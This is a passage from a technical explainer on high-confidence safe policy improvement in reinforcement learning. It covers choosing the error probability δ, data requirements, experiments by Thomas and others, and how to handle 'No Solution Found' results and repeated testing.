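More recent work applies the idea to other kinds of data. *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments* (2026) covers experiments in which the rule for assigning treatments changes as results come in. For every t, it learns a policy from the first t − 1 people and estimates that policy's advantage over a baseline on person t. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) uses lower bounds on differences to decide how many answers a language model should generate before a scoring rule picks one. The method generates only one answer unless some larger number has a positive lower bound on its improvement over a single answer.

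### Choosing δ from the cost of each mistake

A smaller δ requires a wider margin. For the 400 returns with a mean of 0.70, the clipped bound is 0.651 at δ = 0.05, 0.636 at δ = 0.01 and 0.617 at δ = 0.001. Cutting the allowed error probability by a factor of 50, from 0.05 to 0.001, lowers the bound by 0.034. If J_min stays fixed, the candidate then needs the same mean as it would with δ at 0.05 and J_min raised by 0.034.

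The t-test's bound falls by only about 0.015 over the same range, but approximate methods can be unreliable at very small δ. The normal approximation is usually least accurate for rare events. A bootstrap with 2,000 resamples has only about two means below its 0.1% point, so its bound at δ = 0.001 depends on those few random resamples.

The choice of δ involves two costs. C_bad is the cost of deploying a bad policy, and C_refuse is the cost of receiving NSF when the candidate was good. With b, α and p as before (the share of candidates that are bad, and the probabilities that a bad and a good candidate pass), the expected cost of one run is

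$$b\,\alpha\,C_{\text{bad}} + (1-b)(1-p)\,C_{\text{refuse}}$$

A smaller δ reduces α but also reduces p. Suppose half of all candidates are bad and pass with probability δ, while good candidates are three standard errors above J_min. A good candidate then passes a test based on the normal distribution with probability 0.96 at δ = 0.10, 0.91 at 0.05, 0.75 at 0.01 and 0.46 at 0.001. The expected costs, in multiples of C_refuse, are:

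| C_bad / C_refuse | δ = 0.10 | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.071 | **0.069** | 0.130 | 0.268 |
| 10 | 0.521 | 0.294 | **0.175** | 0.273 |
| 100 | 5.02 | 2.54 | 0.625 | **0.318** |

Thomas takes 25,000 visitors as a week of data for a small company. With that many visitors, keeping the current policy instead of the improved one loses about 160 clicks a week. Running a policy that shows both groups of advertisements equally often would lose about 405. The ratio for the website is therefore about 2.5, and of the four error probabilities, 0.05 then gives the smallest expected loss. In medicine, a refusal delays a modest improvement and a bad policy could kill patients, so the ratio could be in the hundreds or more.

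The harm from a bad policy depends as much on how long it runs before someone notices as on how bad it is. A company that checks its clicks daily can accept a larger error probability δ than one that checks them quarterly.

The calculation depends on b, which the user rarely knows. If nine candidates in ten are bad, 0.01 is the best value of δ even when the two mistakes are equally harmful. But the table assumes the worst case, in which every bad candidate passes with probability δ. A candidate two standard errors below J_min passes a test at δ = 0.05 about once in 7,500 times. The probability of deploying a disastrous policy is therefore usually much smaller than δ, provided the bound is reliable.

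The user should also consider how often the algorithm will run. As Thomas notes, the probability of accepting at least one bad policy in k runs can be as large as kδ. For weekly runs over a year, δ = 0.05 gives 52 × 0.05 = 2.6, which sets no limit because a probability can't exceed 1, while δ = 0.001 limits the probability for the year to about 5%.

How the algorithm chooses its candidate matters more when δ is small. *CSPI-MT* (Kallus, 2024) studies policies that treat everyone whose score is above a cutoff, and proposes ways to choose cutoffs that are likely to pass the test. These outperformed earlier methods most when the safety requirement was strict and the data were noisy.

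### What the user may change after the safety test

The user may change J_min after seeing the result, as long as the candidate and δ stay the same. The safety test computes its lower bound from the candidate, the test data and δ, and uses J_min only in the final comparison. The algorithm returns a bad policy π only if

$$\text{lower bound} \;\ge\; J_{\min} \;>\; J(\pi)$$

The bound must then be higher than the true expected return, which happens with probability at most δ. This holds for every J_min, including one the user picks after seeing the bound.

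In the example with 400 returns, the clipped bound is 0.651, so the algorithm reports NSF at J_min = 0.66. The user may lower J_min to 0.65 and accept the policy. The error probability is still at most 0.05, but the guarantee is weaker. If 0.66 was the current policy's return, the user accepts a possible loss of 0.01.

For the same reason, the formal guarantee still holds when the baseline is an estimate, even one computed from the test data. The probability of returning a policy whose expected return is below the estimate is at most δ, but the estimate may differ from the current policy's true return.

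Changing δ after the test makes the reported value misleading. In the example, the candidate fails at J_min = 0.66 with δ = 0.05 but would pass with δ = 0.13. If the user is willing to raise δ as far as 0.20 whenever a candidate fails, the procedure can return a bad policy with probability up to 0.20, whatever δ the user reports. Lowering δ to 0.001 after a candidate passes at 0.05 doesn't tighten the guarantee, even if the candidate also passes at 0.001. The user would have accepted it even if it had failed at 0.001, so the bound on the procedure's error probability is still 0.05.

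After the algorithm returns No Solution Found, the user also may not test a new candidate on the same data, for the same reason that the algorithm may not test a runner-up. According to UMass, the next run must use entirely new data for its safety test. Switching from the clipped bound to the t-test because the clipped bound failed also counts as a second attempt, so it requires new data too.

### The risk quantification plot

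Thomas proposes a *risk quantification plot*, which shows the lower bound for every value of δ, because a single lower bound at 95% confidence does not show how bad a policy might be at other confidence levels. The horizontal axis is the expected return and the vertical axis is the confidence, 1−δ. Vertical lines mark the current policy's observed return and an estimate of the new policy's return.

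His example is the advertising test that gave the clipped lower bound of 0.00447 from 100,000 simulated visitors. The current policy produced 90% of the trajectories, and a policy that chose between the two groups of advertisements at random produced the other 10%.

| Quantity | Clicks per visit | Compared with the current policy |
|---|---|---|
| Current policy, observed | 0.00432 | |
| New policy, 95% lower bound | 0.00447 | +3% |
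| New policy, estimate | 0.00484 | +12% |
| New policy, true rate | 0.00496 | +15% |

The estimate comes from a form of weighted importance sampling, which is biased towards the behaviour policies' performance. Those policies are worse than the new one, so the estimate is too low.

Thomas calls the plot "exceptionally compelling evidence" for deploying the new policy. The curve passes the current policy's rate at a confidence above 95%, so the new policy would pass with J_min = 0.00432 and δ = 0.05. But this treats 0.00432 as exact. If a real company had estimated it from the 90,000 visitors who saw the current policy, it would have to split δ between two bounds, each at 97.5% confidence. The upper bound on the current policy's rate would be about 0.00446, assuming independent clicks, and the lower bound on the new policy's rate would be below 0.00447, so the new policy might well have failed.

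Each point in the plot is a valid bound for a user who chose its δ beforehand, but the bounds do not all hold at once with the stated confidence. A bound at 50% confidence may be too high in half of all uses, so the chance that at least one point on the curve is wrong can be much larger than 5%. A user who finds where the curve crosses the current policy's rate and reports the confidence there is choosing δ after seeing the results. The user should instead fix the confidence first, then compare the bound at that confidence with any J_min of interest.

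If all the bounds used the same clipping threshold c, the bounds at confidences above 95% would be lower than the 95% bound, so they would be correct whenever the 95% bound was. But Thomas's algorithm chooses c separately for each δ, so even the part of the curve above 95% confidence has no joint guarantee.

Theocharous and colleagues drew similar "risk plots" for the banks' policies. When they compared the three kinds of bound on the second bank's data, the bootstrap gave the highest confidence for a given return, followed by the t-test and the clipped bound. The same policy can look more or less risky depending on the method, so the user should also choose the method before seeing the plot.

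### Entering the two settings in the Seldonian Toolkit

The Seldonian Toolkit is a software library for algorithms of this kind. Seldonian Toolkit's *Tutorial H* applies it to a maze on a 3×3 grid, where the behaviour policy chooses each of four directions with probability 0.25. The user gives the software 1,000 recorded episodes, each with the probabilities of the actions taken, and types the constraint

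`J_pi_new_IS >= -0.25`

with δ = 0.05. The name on the left stands for the new policy's expected discounted return, and the ending "IS" selects ordinary importance sampling. With the ending "PDIS", the software uses per-decision importance sampling instead.

The threshold of −0.25 is the behaviour policy's average return over 10,000 additional episodes, so it is an estimate, but the software treats it as exact. The tutorial uses a t-test, which works with negative returns, so the user doesn't have to convert the threshold to the 0-to-1 scale. The t-test also makes the guarantee approximate.

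In the tutorial's example run, the candidate passed the safety test. The tutorial then repeats the procedure on 20 new data sets for each of ten amounts of data, from about 5 episodes to 1,000, and checks every returned policy by running it for another 1,000 episodes. With about 1,000 episodes of data, the algorithm always returned a policy, and no returned policy fell below −0.25. However, 20 trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%, so they cannot confirm a limit of 5%. The tutorial warns that with about ten episodes or fewer, the t-test can make the failure rate exceed δ.

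The Seldonian Toolkit's *Tutorial C* explains how to enter several constraints, each with its own δ. A comment in its code labels these values "confidence levels", but the software treats them as error probabilities. A user who entered 0.95 to get 95% confidence would allow the algorithm to return a bad policy in up to 95% of uses.

The software returns either the solution or "NSF", along with the true-or-false result of the safety test. A separate command shows the margin. The software writes each constraint as a quantity that must be zero or less, and reports an upper bound on that quantity. For the maze, the quantity is −0.25 − J(π). If the upper bound were −0.03, the lower bound on the policy's expected return would be −0.22, and the user could claim that higher minimum without another test.

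## How much data does it take before a policy is returned?

With few trajectories, even a perfect policy cannot pass the safety test, because the clipped bound always subtracts a term that depends only on the threshold c, the error probability δ and the number of test trajectories.

### The smallest record that can pass

Suppose that every importance weight equals 1, that c is 1, and that every recorded return is 1, the highest possible value. The standard deviation is then zero, and the policy passes if

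$$1-\frac{7\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)} \ge J_{\min}$$

With J_min = 0.9, this takes 88 test trajectories at δ = 0.05 and 125 at δ = 0.01. The 2015 algorithm tests on four fifths of the recorded trajectories, so the user needs 110 or 157 in total. With fewer, the algorithm returns No Solution Found (NSF), no matter how good the policy is.

Other exact methods can manage with less data, but there is a limit for them too. Imagine a bad policy that earns 1 with a probability just below 0.9 and otherwise earns 0. The chance that all n of its returns are 1 is almost 0.9ⁿ. Any method that accepts a perfect record will accept this policy that often, and 0.9ⁿ falls below 0.05 only at n = 29. The betting bound reaches this limit on a perfect record if the gambler always stakes the maximum. At δ = 0.05, the smallest numbers of test trajectories are:

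| J_min | Clipped bound, c = 1 | Hoeffding | Any exact method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19 | 6 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 88 | 150 | 29 |
| 0.99 | 862 | 14,979 | 299 |

The t-test has no such minimum. As in the example of the surviving patients, it gives a "lower bound" of 1 for any perfect record, even one with only two returns.

### Variance, episode length and distance from the old policy

Real returns vary, which increases the amount of data needed. In the earlier example, returns had a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.20, and 400 returns were too few for the clipped bound to pass at J_min = 0.66. The clipped bound would need about 530 returns, and the t-test about 70. If the standard deviation were 0.40, the clipped bound would need about 1,130 and the t-test about 270.

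For the t-test, the requirement is roughly

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.645\, s}{J(\pi)-J_{\min}}\right)^2$$

at δ = 0.05, where s is the standard deviation of the weighted returns. Doubling s or halving the policy's lead over J_min quadruples the number of trajectories.

Long episodes and large changes to the policy both increase s through the importance weights. To see their effect alone, suppose that every return is exactly 0.70 and J_min is 0.60. The old policy shows each of two groups of advertisements with probability 0.5, and the new policy shows group A more often. The t-test then needs about this many test trajectories:

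| New policy's probability of group A | 5 visits | 10 visits | 20 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 29 | 64 | 160 |
| 0.75 | 270 | 1,100 | 11,400 |
| 0.9 | 1,400 | 18,500 | 2.6 million |
| 1 | 4,100 | 136,000 | 139 million |

At these sizes the policy has only about an even chance of passing, and a 90% chance requires about three times as many trajectories. The larger numbers are also underestimates, because the t-test's normal approximation is poor when a few trajectories have most of the weight.

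Mixing the new policy with the old one, as described earlier, reduces the number of trajectories needed. For ten visits, a policy that always shows group A needs 136,000 trajectories. An equal mixture of that policy and the old one shows group A with probability 0.75 and needs 1,100.

### The experiments of 2015

Thomas and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated problems where they could measure the true expected return of every policy it returned. Thomas repeated and extended the tests in the dissertation.

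The first problem was a 4×4 grid. The program starts in one corner, has at most ten steps to reach the opposite one, and loses a point at every step. Thomas simplified the rewards of the earlier maze because even well-tuned ordinary algorithms needed surprisingly many trajectories to solve it. The hand-made initial policy had an expected return of 0.22 and almost always reached the goal in time. With 50 trajectories, only the bootstrap version with cross-validation ever changed the policy. With 700, every version improved it.

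Mountain car, the problem with the underpowered car, shows most clearly how much more data an exact bound requires. The exact version needed 900 trajectories to change the policy, or 400 with cross-validation, and never changed it in 100 trials with 50 trajectories each. The bootstrap version needed only about 50. With 5,000 trajectories, all versions found an optimal policy. In the dissertation, however, the bootstrap version used weighted importance sampling, which biases the estimate towards the old policy's return, so its result from 50 trajectories is weaker evidence of improvement than the exact version's result from 900.

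On the simulated advertising website, Thomas reports improvements from the records of a few thousand visitors, and from as few as 1,000 with the bootstrap. Thomas estimates that a small company gets 25,000 visitors a week, so a few thousand is about a day's traffic. But the dissertation's plots for this problem start at 10,000 visitors, and each plotted result is an average over only ten trials.

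Cross-validation helped the exact version most. On the grid, it considerably improved the performance of the policies that version returned, but slightly lowered the bootstrap version's performance at 700 trajectories. Thomas's explanation is that overfitting was no longer a problem with that many trajectories, so cross-validation only ruled out good policies.

### Error rates far below the limit

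Thomas and colleagues also counted how often the program accepted a policy whose return was below J_min, the initial policy's estimated return. This never happened on the grid or the advertising problem. On mountain car it happened in fewer than 0.6% of cases, whichever bound they used, although δ allowed 5%.

These rates come from Daedalus2, which improves the policy repeatedly, not from the algorithm that runs once on a fixed dataset. Daedalus2 reuses its test data, so its formal guarantee covers only the period up to the first policy change. The low error rates are therefore reassuring, but they don't measure how cautious the bounds are. An error can occur only when a candidate policy is bad, and many candidates were probably good because the initial policies left so much room for improvement. A harder problem, where most candidates are worse than the old policy, would give the bounds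 more chances to fail.

On mountain car, the more cautious exact version needed 18 times as many trajectories as the bootstrap version, or 8 times as many with cross-validation. In an application, the old policy would have to keep running while someone collected the extra data.

Thomas had expected to need more data. In the first experiments, which combined ordinary importance sampling with Hoeffding's inequality, a decent lower bound required millions of trajectories on a problem with two situations and two actions. The dissertation presents the later results as proof that the task is tractable, but it lists problems that remained intractable, particularly those with very long trajectories or a new policy very different from the old one. These problems are hard because each factor multiplies the other's effect, as the table above shows.

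Related methods also need a lot of data. For the guarantee with a tolerated loss ζ, *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* calls the data required for each pair of situation and action "substantial". Practical versions therefore keep the old policy where data are scarce.

### Hi-CoLA and the control of bus routes

*Hi-CoLA* (Kang, Koutsopoulos and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent attempt to make the 2015 bound practical. It studies buses that follow a fixed route but may detour to pick up passengers who have requested a ride. At certain stops, a policy decides whether the bus should make the next detour. The reward is the number of passengers served, and a bad detour can lose passengers waiting further along the route.

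Kang and colleagues wanted to search for a policy with a high lower bound, but computing the clipped bound for every policy is slow. It also gives a search little guidance, because a trajectory whose weighted return is above the threshold c contributes the same amount after a small change to the policy. They therefore train a neural network to predict the bound from the policy's parameters. One round of the method works as follows:

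1. Run the current policy and record its trajectories.
2. Create many variants by adding random noise to its parameters, and keep those whose action probabilities are close to the current policy's.
3. Compute the clipped bound for each variant from the recorded trajectories, with δ = 0.1.
4. Train the network on these pairs of policies and bounds.
5. Adjust the policy in small steps to raise the predicted bound, and stop when it has moved too far from the current policy.

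The resulting policy then runs on the buses and produces data for the next round.

The main test used a simulated route with five fixed stops and four optional ones. Kang and colleagues compared the average number of passengers per hour in the worst 5% of results. They ran every method from each of two starting policies, one that followed a simple rule about waiting passengers and one that made each detour with probability 0.5.

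| Method | Start: simple rule | Start: random detours |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 57.1 | 53.6 |
| Daedalus | 57.5 | 56.3 |
| TD3+BC | 60.0 | 53.8 |
| CQL | 62.0 | 55.7 |
| IQL | 61.4 | 61.1 |
| Hi-CoLA | 63.5 | 63.4 |

TD3+BC, CQL and IQL are standard offline algorithms that don't let the user set a minimum expected return. Daedalus is the repeated version of the 2015 algorithm, also with δ = 0.1. Hi-CoLA did best from both starting policies, and its result hardly depended on their quality. In a smaller test with three fixed stops and two optional ones, both the 90% lower bound and the number of passengers rose after every round.

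Kang and colleagues' guarantee is not exact, although they describe the improvements as certified. The network only approximates the bound, and the method makes no allowance for the network's errors. The same trajectories also supply the bounds for many policies, and step 5 looks for the policy with the highest predicted bound, which favours policies whose bounds are too high by chance. The method has no safety test on separate data. A test using new trajectories from the old policy would be simple to add, because the proof for the 2015 algorithm allows any kind of search.

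The study also does not report how often a new policy was worse than the old one. It does not give the number of trajectories used in each round either, so it is unclear whether Daedalus's small gains came from a cautious method or from having little data.

Kang and colleagues also simulated a real bus route through a medical district in Chicago, where the detour to a hospital adds about six minutes. Performance rose steadily during training. The starting policy stayed on the fixed route with probability 0.99, which makes large changes hard to evaluate. If a new policy made the detour half the time, each recorded detour would multiply a trajectory's weight by 50, and two detours would multiply it by 2,500. Making small changes over many short rounds avoids such weights but requires new data each round.

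### How often newer tests end without a policy

*Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues, 2025) reports how often its algorithm returns "No Solution". The algorithm controls one player who has to cooperate with unfamiliar teammates. The user supplies a short list of policies, and the algorithm tests each one on recorded games, dividing δ by the number of policies. It returns the best policy that passes.

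In one of the three games tested, two players with different skill levels collect food on a grid for 25 steps, and the policy must meet a minimum expected return. With fewer than 5,000 recorded episodes, the algorithm could not consistently return a policy. With 10,000 episodes, it returned one in about 75% of runs when it used the t-test, and slightly less often when it used the exact bound. Neither version ever returned a policy whose expected return was below the minimum.

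For comparison, Zorzi and colleagues ran a method that always picks the policy with the highest estimated return. It sometimes chose a policy below the minimum on small records, but not with 5,000 episodes or more. The safe algorithm began to return policies regularly at about the same size. A user could not have known in advance that the simple method would be reliable at that size, because this depended on how far apart the four candidates were.

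The method of estimating returns mattered more than the choice of bound. Zorzi and colleagues used a *doubly robust* estimate, which predicts a policy's return from a model of the game and the teammates, then uses importance weights to correct the model's errors. If the model is good, the weights multiply only small errors and the estimate varies less. In a two-player version of blackjack that lasts up to ten turns, the doubly robust estimate first produced solutions at 5,000 games. Per-decision importance sampling, which uses no model, produced none even at 10,000 games with either bound.

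The third game was much smaller, and its requirement was about how often the players agreed. With 20 episodes of data, δ = 0.15 and the t-test, the doubly robust version returned a policy in about 25% of runs and never returned an unacceptable policy. In all three games, the candidate policies existed before anyone looked at the data. An algorithm that also has to search for its candidate, as the 2015 algorithm does, would need more data.

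Even problems with one decision per person can require a lot of data if the effects are small. In the text-message study by Cho and colleagues, no importance weight exceeded 2, but with 13,000 people, some policies exceeded a requirement by as little as 0.008 standard errors. A normal-based test requires a margin of 1.645 standard errors, and the study would need about 550 million people for such a small margin to reach that size.

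In the same study, methods needed far more data to return a policy with exact bounds than with approximate ones. With approximate bounds and samples of 1,000 people, SNPL returned a new policy about 30 percentage points more often than the best alternative, a relative increase of 50%, which implies rates of roughly 90% and 60%. With exact bounds and samples of 8,000, the rates were roughly 80% and 20%. The best alternative with an exact bound returned a policy less often with 12,000 people than the best alternative with an approximate bound did with 1,000.

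Sawarni and colleagues prove how the amount of data needed in such one-decision problems depends on the policy that produced the records. Let κ be the smallest probability with which anyone in the records received either treatment, and let n be the number of people. Their bound on how far an ordinary learned policy falls short of the best one is proportional to 1/(κ√n). If κ drops from 0.5 to 0.1, achieving the same bound takes 25 times as many people. An organisation that wants to learn from its records later can greatly reduce the data it will need by giving every option a reasonable chance now.

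### Estimating the chance of a refusal in advance

A user can often work out how likely a refusal is before running the test. In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming (2026) derive a formula for this in a related problem, selecting recorded episodes for a robot to imitate when the user limits the share that may be unsafe. Their method ranks all episodes by a learned safety score, obtains safe-or-unsafe labels for 200 randomly drawn episodes, and certifies the selection only if the labels provide enough evidence.

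In the experiments, the limit on the share of unsafe episodes was 25% and δ was 0.1. The strictest selection contains the top 15% of episodes, so it has about 30 of the 200 labeled episodes. If it has exactly 30, it passes this first test only if at most four are unsafe. The chance of passing is about 98% if the true share of unsafe episodes is 5%, 82% if it is 10% and 26% if it is 20%, even though all three shares are under the limit.

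The method certified its selection for four of fifteen simulated robot tasks. It marked its selection as uncertified for the other eleven, but the robot's policy still kept its average cost within the limit on eight of them. The certificate covers the training data, not the policy, so the two results are not strictly comparable, but they show how often the method can withhold a certificate even when the resulting policy is acceptable.

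For the 2015 algorithm with a t-test, the chance that a candidate passes is approximately

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{(J(\pi)-J_{\min})\sqrt{n}}{s} - z_{1-\delta}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z₁₋δ is 1.645 for δ = 0.05. The earlier candidate with an expected return of 0.72 and a standard deviation of 0.5 had about a 77% chance of passing at J_min = 0.66 with 400 test trajectories. With 200 the chance is about 52%, and with 800 it is 96%. A user who sees these numbers may prefer to wait for more data before using up the only test.

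Because of overfitting, the formula usually overestimates a candidate's chance of passing the safety test when it uses estimates from the training set. In Thomas's preliminary tests, candidates that the program predicted would pass often failed.

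## What should be done after No Solution Found?

"No Solution Found" (NSF) means one candidate failed one test. The user then has to work out why it failed, which policy to run in the meantime, and how to try again without raising the error probability.

### Five causes of a refusal

The algorithm can return "No Solution Found" because there is too little data, J_min is too high, δ is too small, the candidate policy is poor, or no good policy exists. The output is the same in each case, but the candidate's estimates help to tell them apart. Suppose there are 100 training and 400 test trajectories, J_min is 0.66, the weighted returns have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the safety test is a t-test.

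| δ | Estimate from training set | Estimate from test set | Lower bound | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.65 | too little data |
| 0.001 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.63 | small δ (at 0.05 the bound would be 0.67) |
| 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.61 | poor candidate, because the search overfitted |
| 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.58 | J_min too high, weak search or no good policy |

If the test estimate is 0.69, the user can use it to calculate how much more data to collect. A candidate with a true expected return of 0.69 needs about 750 test trajectories for an even chance of passing, and about 2,400 for a 90% chance. These numbers are uncertain because the test average has a standard error of 0.025. They also tend to be slightly too high, because a good candidate is most likely to fail when its test average is low by chance.

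When both estimates are below J_min, the user should first check the conversion to the 0-to-1 scale and compare J_min with the current policy's return. The user should then repeat the search on the training set with other methods or a wider range of policies, which uses no test data. If very different searches all stop at about 0.62, policies of that kind probably cannot reach J_min. Proving that no good policy exists would require an upper bound on the return of every policy, which the 2015 algorithm does not compute.

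### The fallback

The guarantee treats every refusal as harmless. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), by Thomas and three co-authors, makes this explicit. The paper generalises the 2015 approach to any requirement of the form g ≤ 0, where g measures how far a solution is from being acceptable. For a minimum return, g(π) is J_min − J(π). NSF counts as one more possible output, and it must satisfy every requirement by definition. (The paper prints the condition as g(NSF) > 0, which would make every refusal a violation. This contradicts its own conclusion that an algorithm that always returns NSF is acceptable.)

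The definition makes sense if an acceptable policy is already in use. An advertiser who receives No Solution Found (NSF) keeps the current policy and misses out only on an improvement. According to the paper, the approach may not be viable where someone must make a decision other than NSF.

After No Solution Found, a hospital may have no old treatment policy to keep, either because the disease is new or because the policy relied on a drug that the manufacturer has withdrawn. The old policy may also be unacceptable. If the hospital needs an expected return of at least 0.7 and its current policy achieves 0.6, keeping that policy leaves patients with treatment that falls below the hospital's own minimum.

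Users in this position should decide before the run what they will do if the result is "No Solution Found", such as following expert judgement or starting a small controlled trial. Deploying the failed candidate removes the protection the test provides. In the earlier example of 1,000 runs, a user who deployed every candidate regardless of the test would deploy all 900 bad ones instead of 45.

### Running the algorithm again

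If the current policy is acceptable, the obvious response to NSF is to collect more data and try again. Each run has an error probability of at most δ, but the probability of at least one error grows with the number of runs. For k runs, it is at most min(1, kδ). The 2015 paper on policy improvement misprinted this limit as min(1, 2δ). Thomas (2017) corrected it in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* after Dohyun P. Kim pointed out the mistake. The dissertation already had the correct version.

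The difference is large. Suppose that δ is 0.05, the runs are independent, and every run tests a bad candidate that passes with probability 0.05:

| Runs | Misprinted limit, 2δ | Correct limit, min(1, kδ) | Probability of at least one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 25% | 23% |
| 10 | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| 20 | 10% | 100% | 64% |
| 52 | 10% | 100% | 93% |

If every candidate policy is bad, a user who reruns the algorithm until one passes will eventually get a bad policy. In half of all cases, this takes 14 runs or fewer.

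The last column is 1 − (1−δ)^k. The erratum leaves open whether this is still an upper limit when the runs share training data and so are not independent. It is, as long as every run uses fresh test data. Each candidate is then fixed before anyone looks at its test trajectories, so the chance of an error in that run is at most δ, whatever happened in earlier runs. The chance of no error in all k runs is therefore at least (1−δ)^k.

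### A policy tested until it passes

*Safe Evaluation For Offline Learning* (Radi, Hanna and colleagues, 2022) builds repeated testing into the method. A program learns from another controller's records and should replace that controller once it is good enough. In each round, the program receives new trajectories, trains its policy further on some of them and uses the rest to compute a lower bound on the policy's expected return. It stops when the bound exceeds the average return in the data.

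One experiment tested this on mountain car. It ran for at most ten rounds, each supplying 300 trajectories, 20 for training and 280 for testing. It combined three learning methods with three ways of estimating returns, and used the bootstrap with δ = 0.05 throughout. Two of the learning methods produced policies better than the old controller. A learned model of the car and a doubly robust estimate both detected the improvement, in one case by the fourth round, but weighted importance sampling never did.

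Radi and colleagues use new test data in every round to avoid the multiple comparisons problem. This makes each test valid, apart from the bootstrap's own error, but ten tests at 0.05 can still have a 40% chance of at least one mistake. This risk matters most for their third learning method, which imitates the old controller and at best matched it. Such a policy could be slightly worse than the controller in all ten rounds, giving it ten chances to pass by mistake. Their results are averages over 40 repetitions, which do not show how often a worse policy passed.

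Testing the same policy again after adding data to the old test set also raises the error probability. If a policy's expected return is just below J_min, a normal-based test at δ = 0.05 passes it about 5% of the time. If the user doubles the data after a failure and tests again, the chance that the policy passes at least once is about 8%. If the user keeps adding data and retesting, that chance approaches 100%.

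### Keeping the total error probability at δ

The simplest remedy is to divide δ by the number of planned runs. With ten runs and δ = 0.05, each test uses 0.005, and its margin grows from 1.64 to 2.58 standard errors. The experiment by Radi and colleagues would also have needed more resampling, because they used only 224 bootstrap samples for the doubly robust estimate, and a bound at 0.005 would have depended on the lowest one or two.

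A user who doesn't know how many runs there will be can give run number i an error probability of

$$\delta_i = \frac{\delta}{i(i+1)}$$

These values add up to at most δ, however many runs there are. With δ = 0.05, the first run uses 0.025, the second 0.0083 and the tenth 0.00045, which give margins of 1.96, 2.39 and 3.32 standard errors. Later tests are stricter, but they can use more data if the user waits longer between runs.

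Each new candidate still needs fresh test data, but the old test trajectories can join the training set for the next search.

If the user wants to keep testing one candidate as data arrive, a *confidence sequence* avoids the need to divide δ. It is a series of bounds L₁, L₂, … computed after each new trajectory, with

$$\Pr\big(L_t \le J(\pi)\ \text{for every } t\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

An ordinary bound holds only for a single t chosen beforehand. *An Experimental Design for Anytime-Valid Causal Inference on Multi-Armed Bandits* (2023) explains that organisations running large online experiments need confidence sequences to watch the results continuously and stop early if something goes wrong. The idea dates back to work by Darling and Robbins in 1967.

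The betting method described earlier produces a confidence sequence. By Ville's inequality, if the true mean is m or less, the probability that the gambler *ever* reaches 1/δ units is at most δ. In the example with returns of 0.5 and 0.9, a stake of 1 and J_min = 0.66, the gambler would typically reach the required 20 units after about 150 of the 400 returns. The user could then accept the policy and stop collecting data.

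*Off-policy Confidence Sequences* applies betting to problems with one decision per person. In its experiments, the bounds were not much wider than existing ones that are valid only at a fixed sample size. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* also covers data from a policy that changes during collection, and expected rewards that vary over time. However, a confidence sequence covers only one candidate, so if the user replaces the candidate after looking at the data, the new one needs its own test data and share of δ.

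### Daedalus and Daedalus2

Thomas named Daedalus, the repeated version of the 2015 algorithm, after the mythological father who urged Icarus to be cautious. It keeps a list of accepted policies, which at first contains only the existing one. Each round has four steps:

1. Run the policy on the list with the highest estimated return and collect a set number of trajectories.
2. Add a fifth of them to the training set and use the rest as the test set.
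3. Search for a candidate and test it with error probability δ.
4. Add the candidate to the list if it passes and has a higher estimated return than every policy already there. Then discard the test set.

After NSF, Daedalus runs the best accepted policy for another round. The probability of an error is at most δ per round, and so at most kδ over k rounds. Running a bad policy produces direct evidence about it, so the program can correct a mistake by returning to a better policy on the list once its estimates change.

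Daedalus discards its test data, so its safety tests never get larger. In the advertising experiments, Thomas collected data from 25,000 visitors per round, which left 20,000 for each test. Daedalus2 keeps the old test data and would have 80,000 after four rounds, enough to halve the main part of the margin.

Reusing the data breaks the proof once the policy has changed. Daedalus2 uses the first test set to decide whether to accept the first candidate, and therefore which policy to run next. That policy produces the data from which it selects the second candidate. It then tests the second candidate partly on the first test set, which influenced that selection, so the weighted returns may no longer be correct on average. Daedalus2 also uses test data to decide which accepted policy to run. Until the first change, the existing policy produces all the data regardless of the test results, so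 the guarantee for each round still holds.

Thomas recommends Daedalus2 anyway. An earlier test set can affect later candidates only through decisions about which policy to run, so he expects the bias to be small compared with the conservatism of the exact bound. This is plausible for the clipped bound, which never failed in his simulations, but less convincing for the bootstrap, whose error rate was already close to the limit without any reuse of test data.

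With the same number of trajectories, Daedalus2 tended to find better policies than a single run of the 2015 algorithm. Thomas's explanation is that trajectories from an improved policy provide more information about even better policies than trajectories from the original one. Daedalus2 found nearly optimal policies with hundreds of trajectories on the simplified grid and mountain car, and considerably better policies within 100,000 visitors on the advertising problem. It rarely or never accepted a policy with an expected return below J_min in these experiments.

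### Refusing one situation at a time

When the algorithm returns No Solution Found, it rejects the whole candidate policy, even if the data clearly support some of its changes. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) proposed a method, SPIBB, that keeps the old policy only where data are scarce. If an action occurs fewer than N times in a situation in the data, the new policy must give it the same probability in that situation as the old policy did.

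Suppose doctors give three treatments to patients in a certain condition with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The record contains 50, 30 and 4 cases of these treatments, respectively, and N is 10. The third treatment keeps its probability of 0.2, whatever its four results were. The remaining 0.8 goes to whichever of the first two treatments has the higher estimated value. SPIBB computes these values from a model of the environment built from the average rewards and transition frequencies in the record.

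SPIBB always returns a policy. If every count is below N, that policy is the old one, which has the same effect as NSF. The user cannot demand a minimum return above the old policy's. SPIBB gives the guarantee described earlier: with probability at least 1−δ, the new policy loses at most a slack ζ, where

$$\zeta = \frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2SA\,2^{S}}{\delta}} \;-\; \big(\hat J(\pi_{\text{new}})-\hat J(\pi_{\text{old}})\big)$$

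Here S is the number of situations, A the number of actions, γ the discount factor and V_max the largest possible size of a return. The last term is the improvement the model predicts, so a large predicted improvement reduces the slack.

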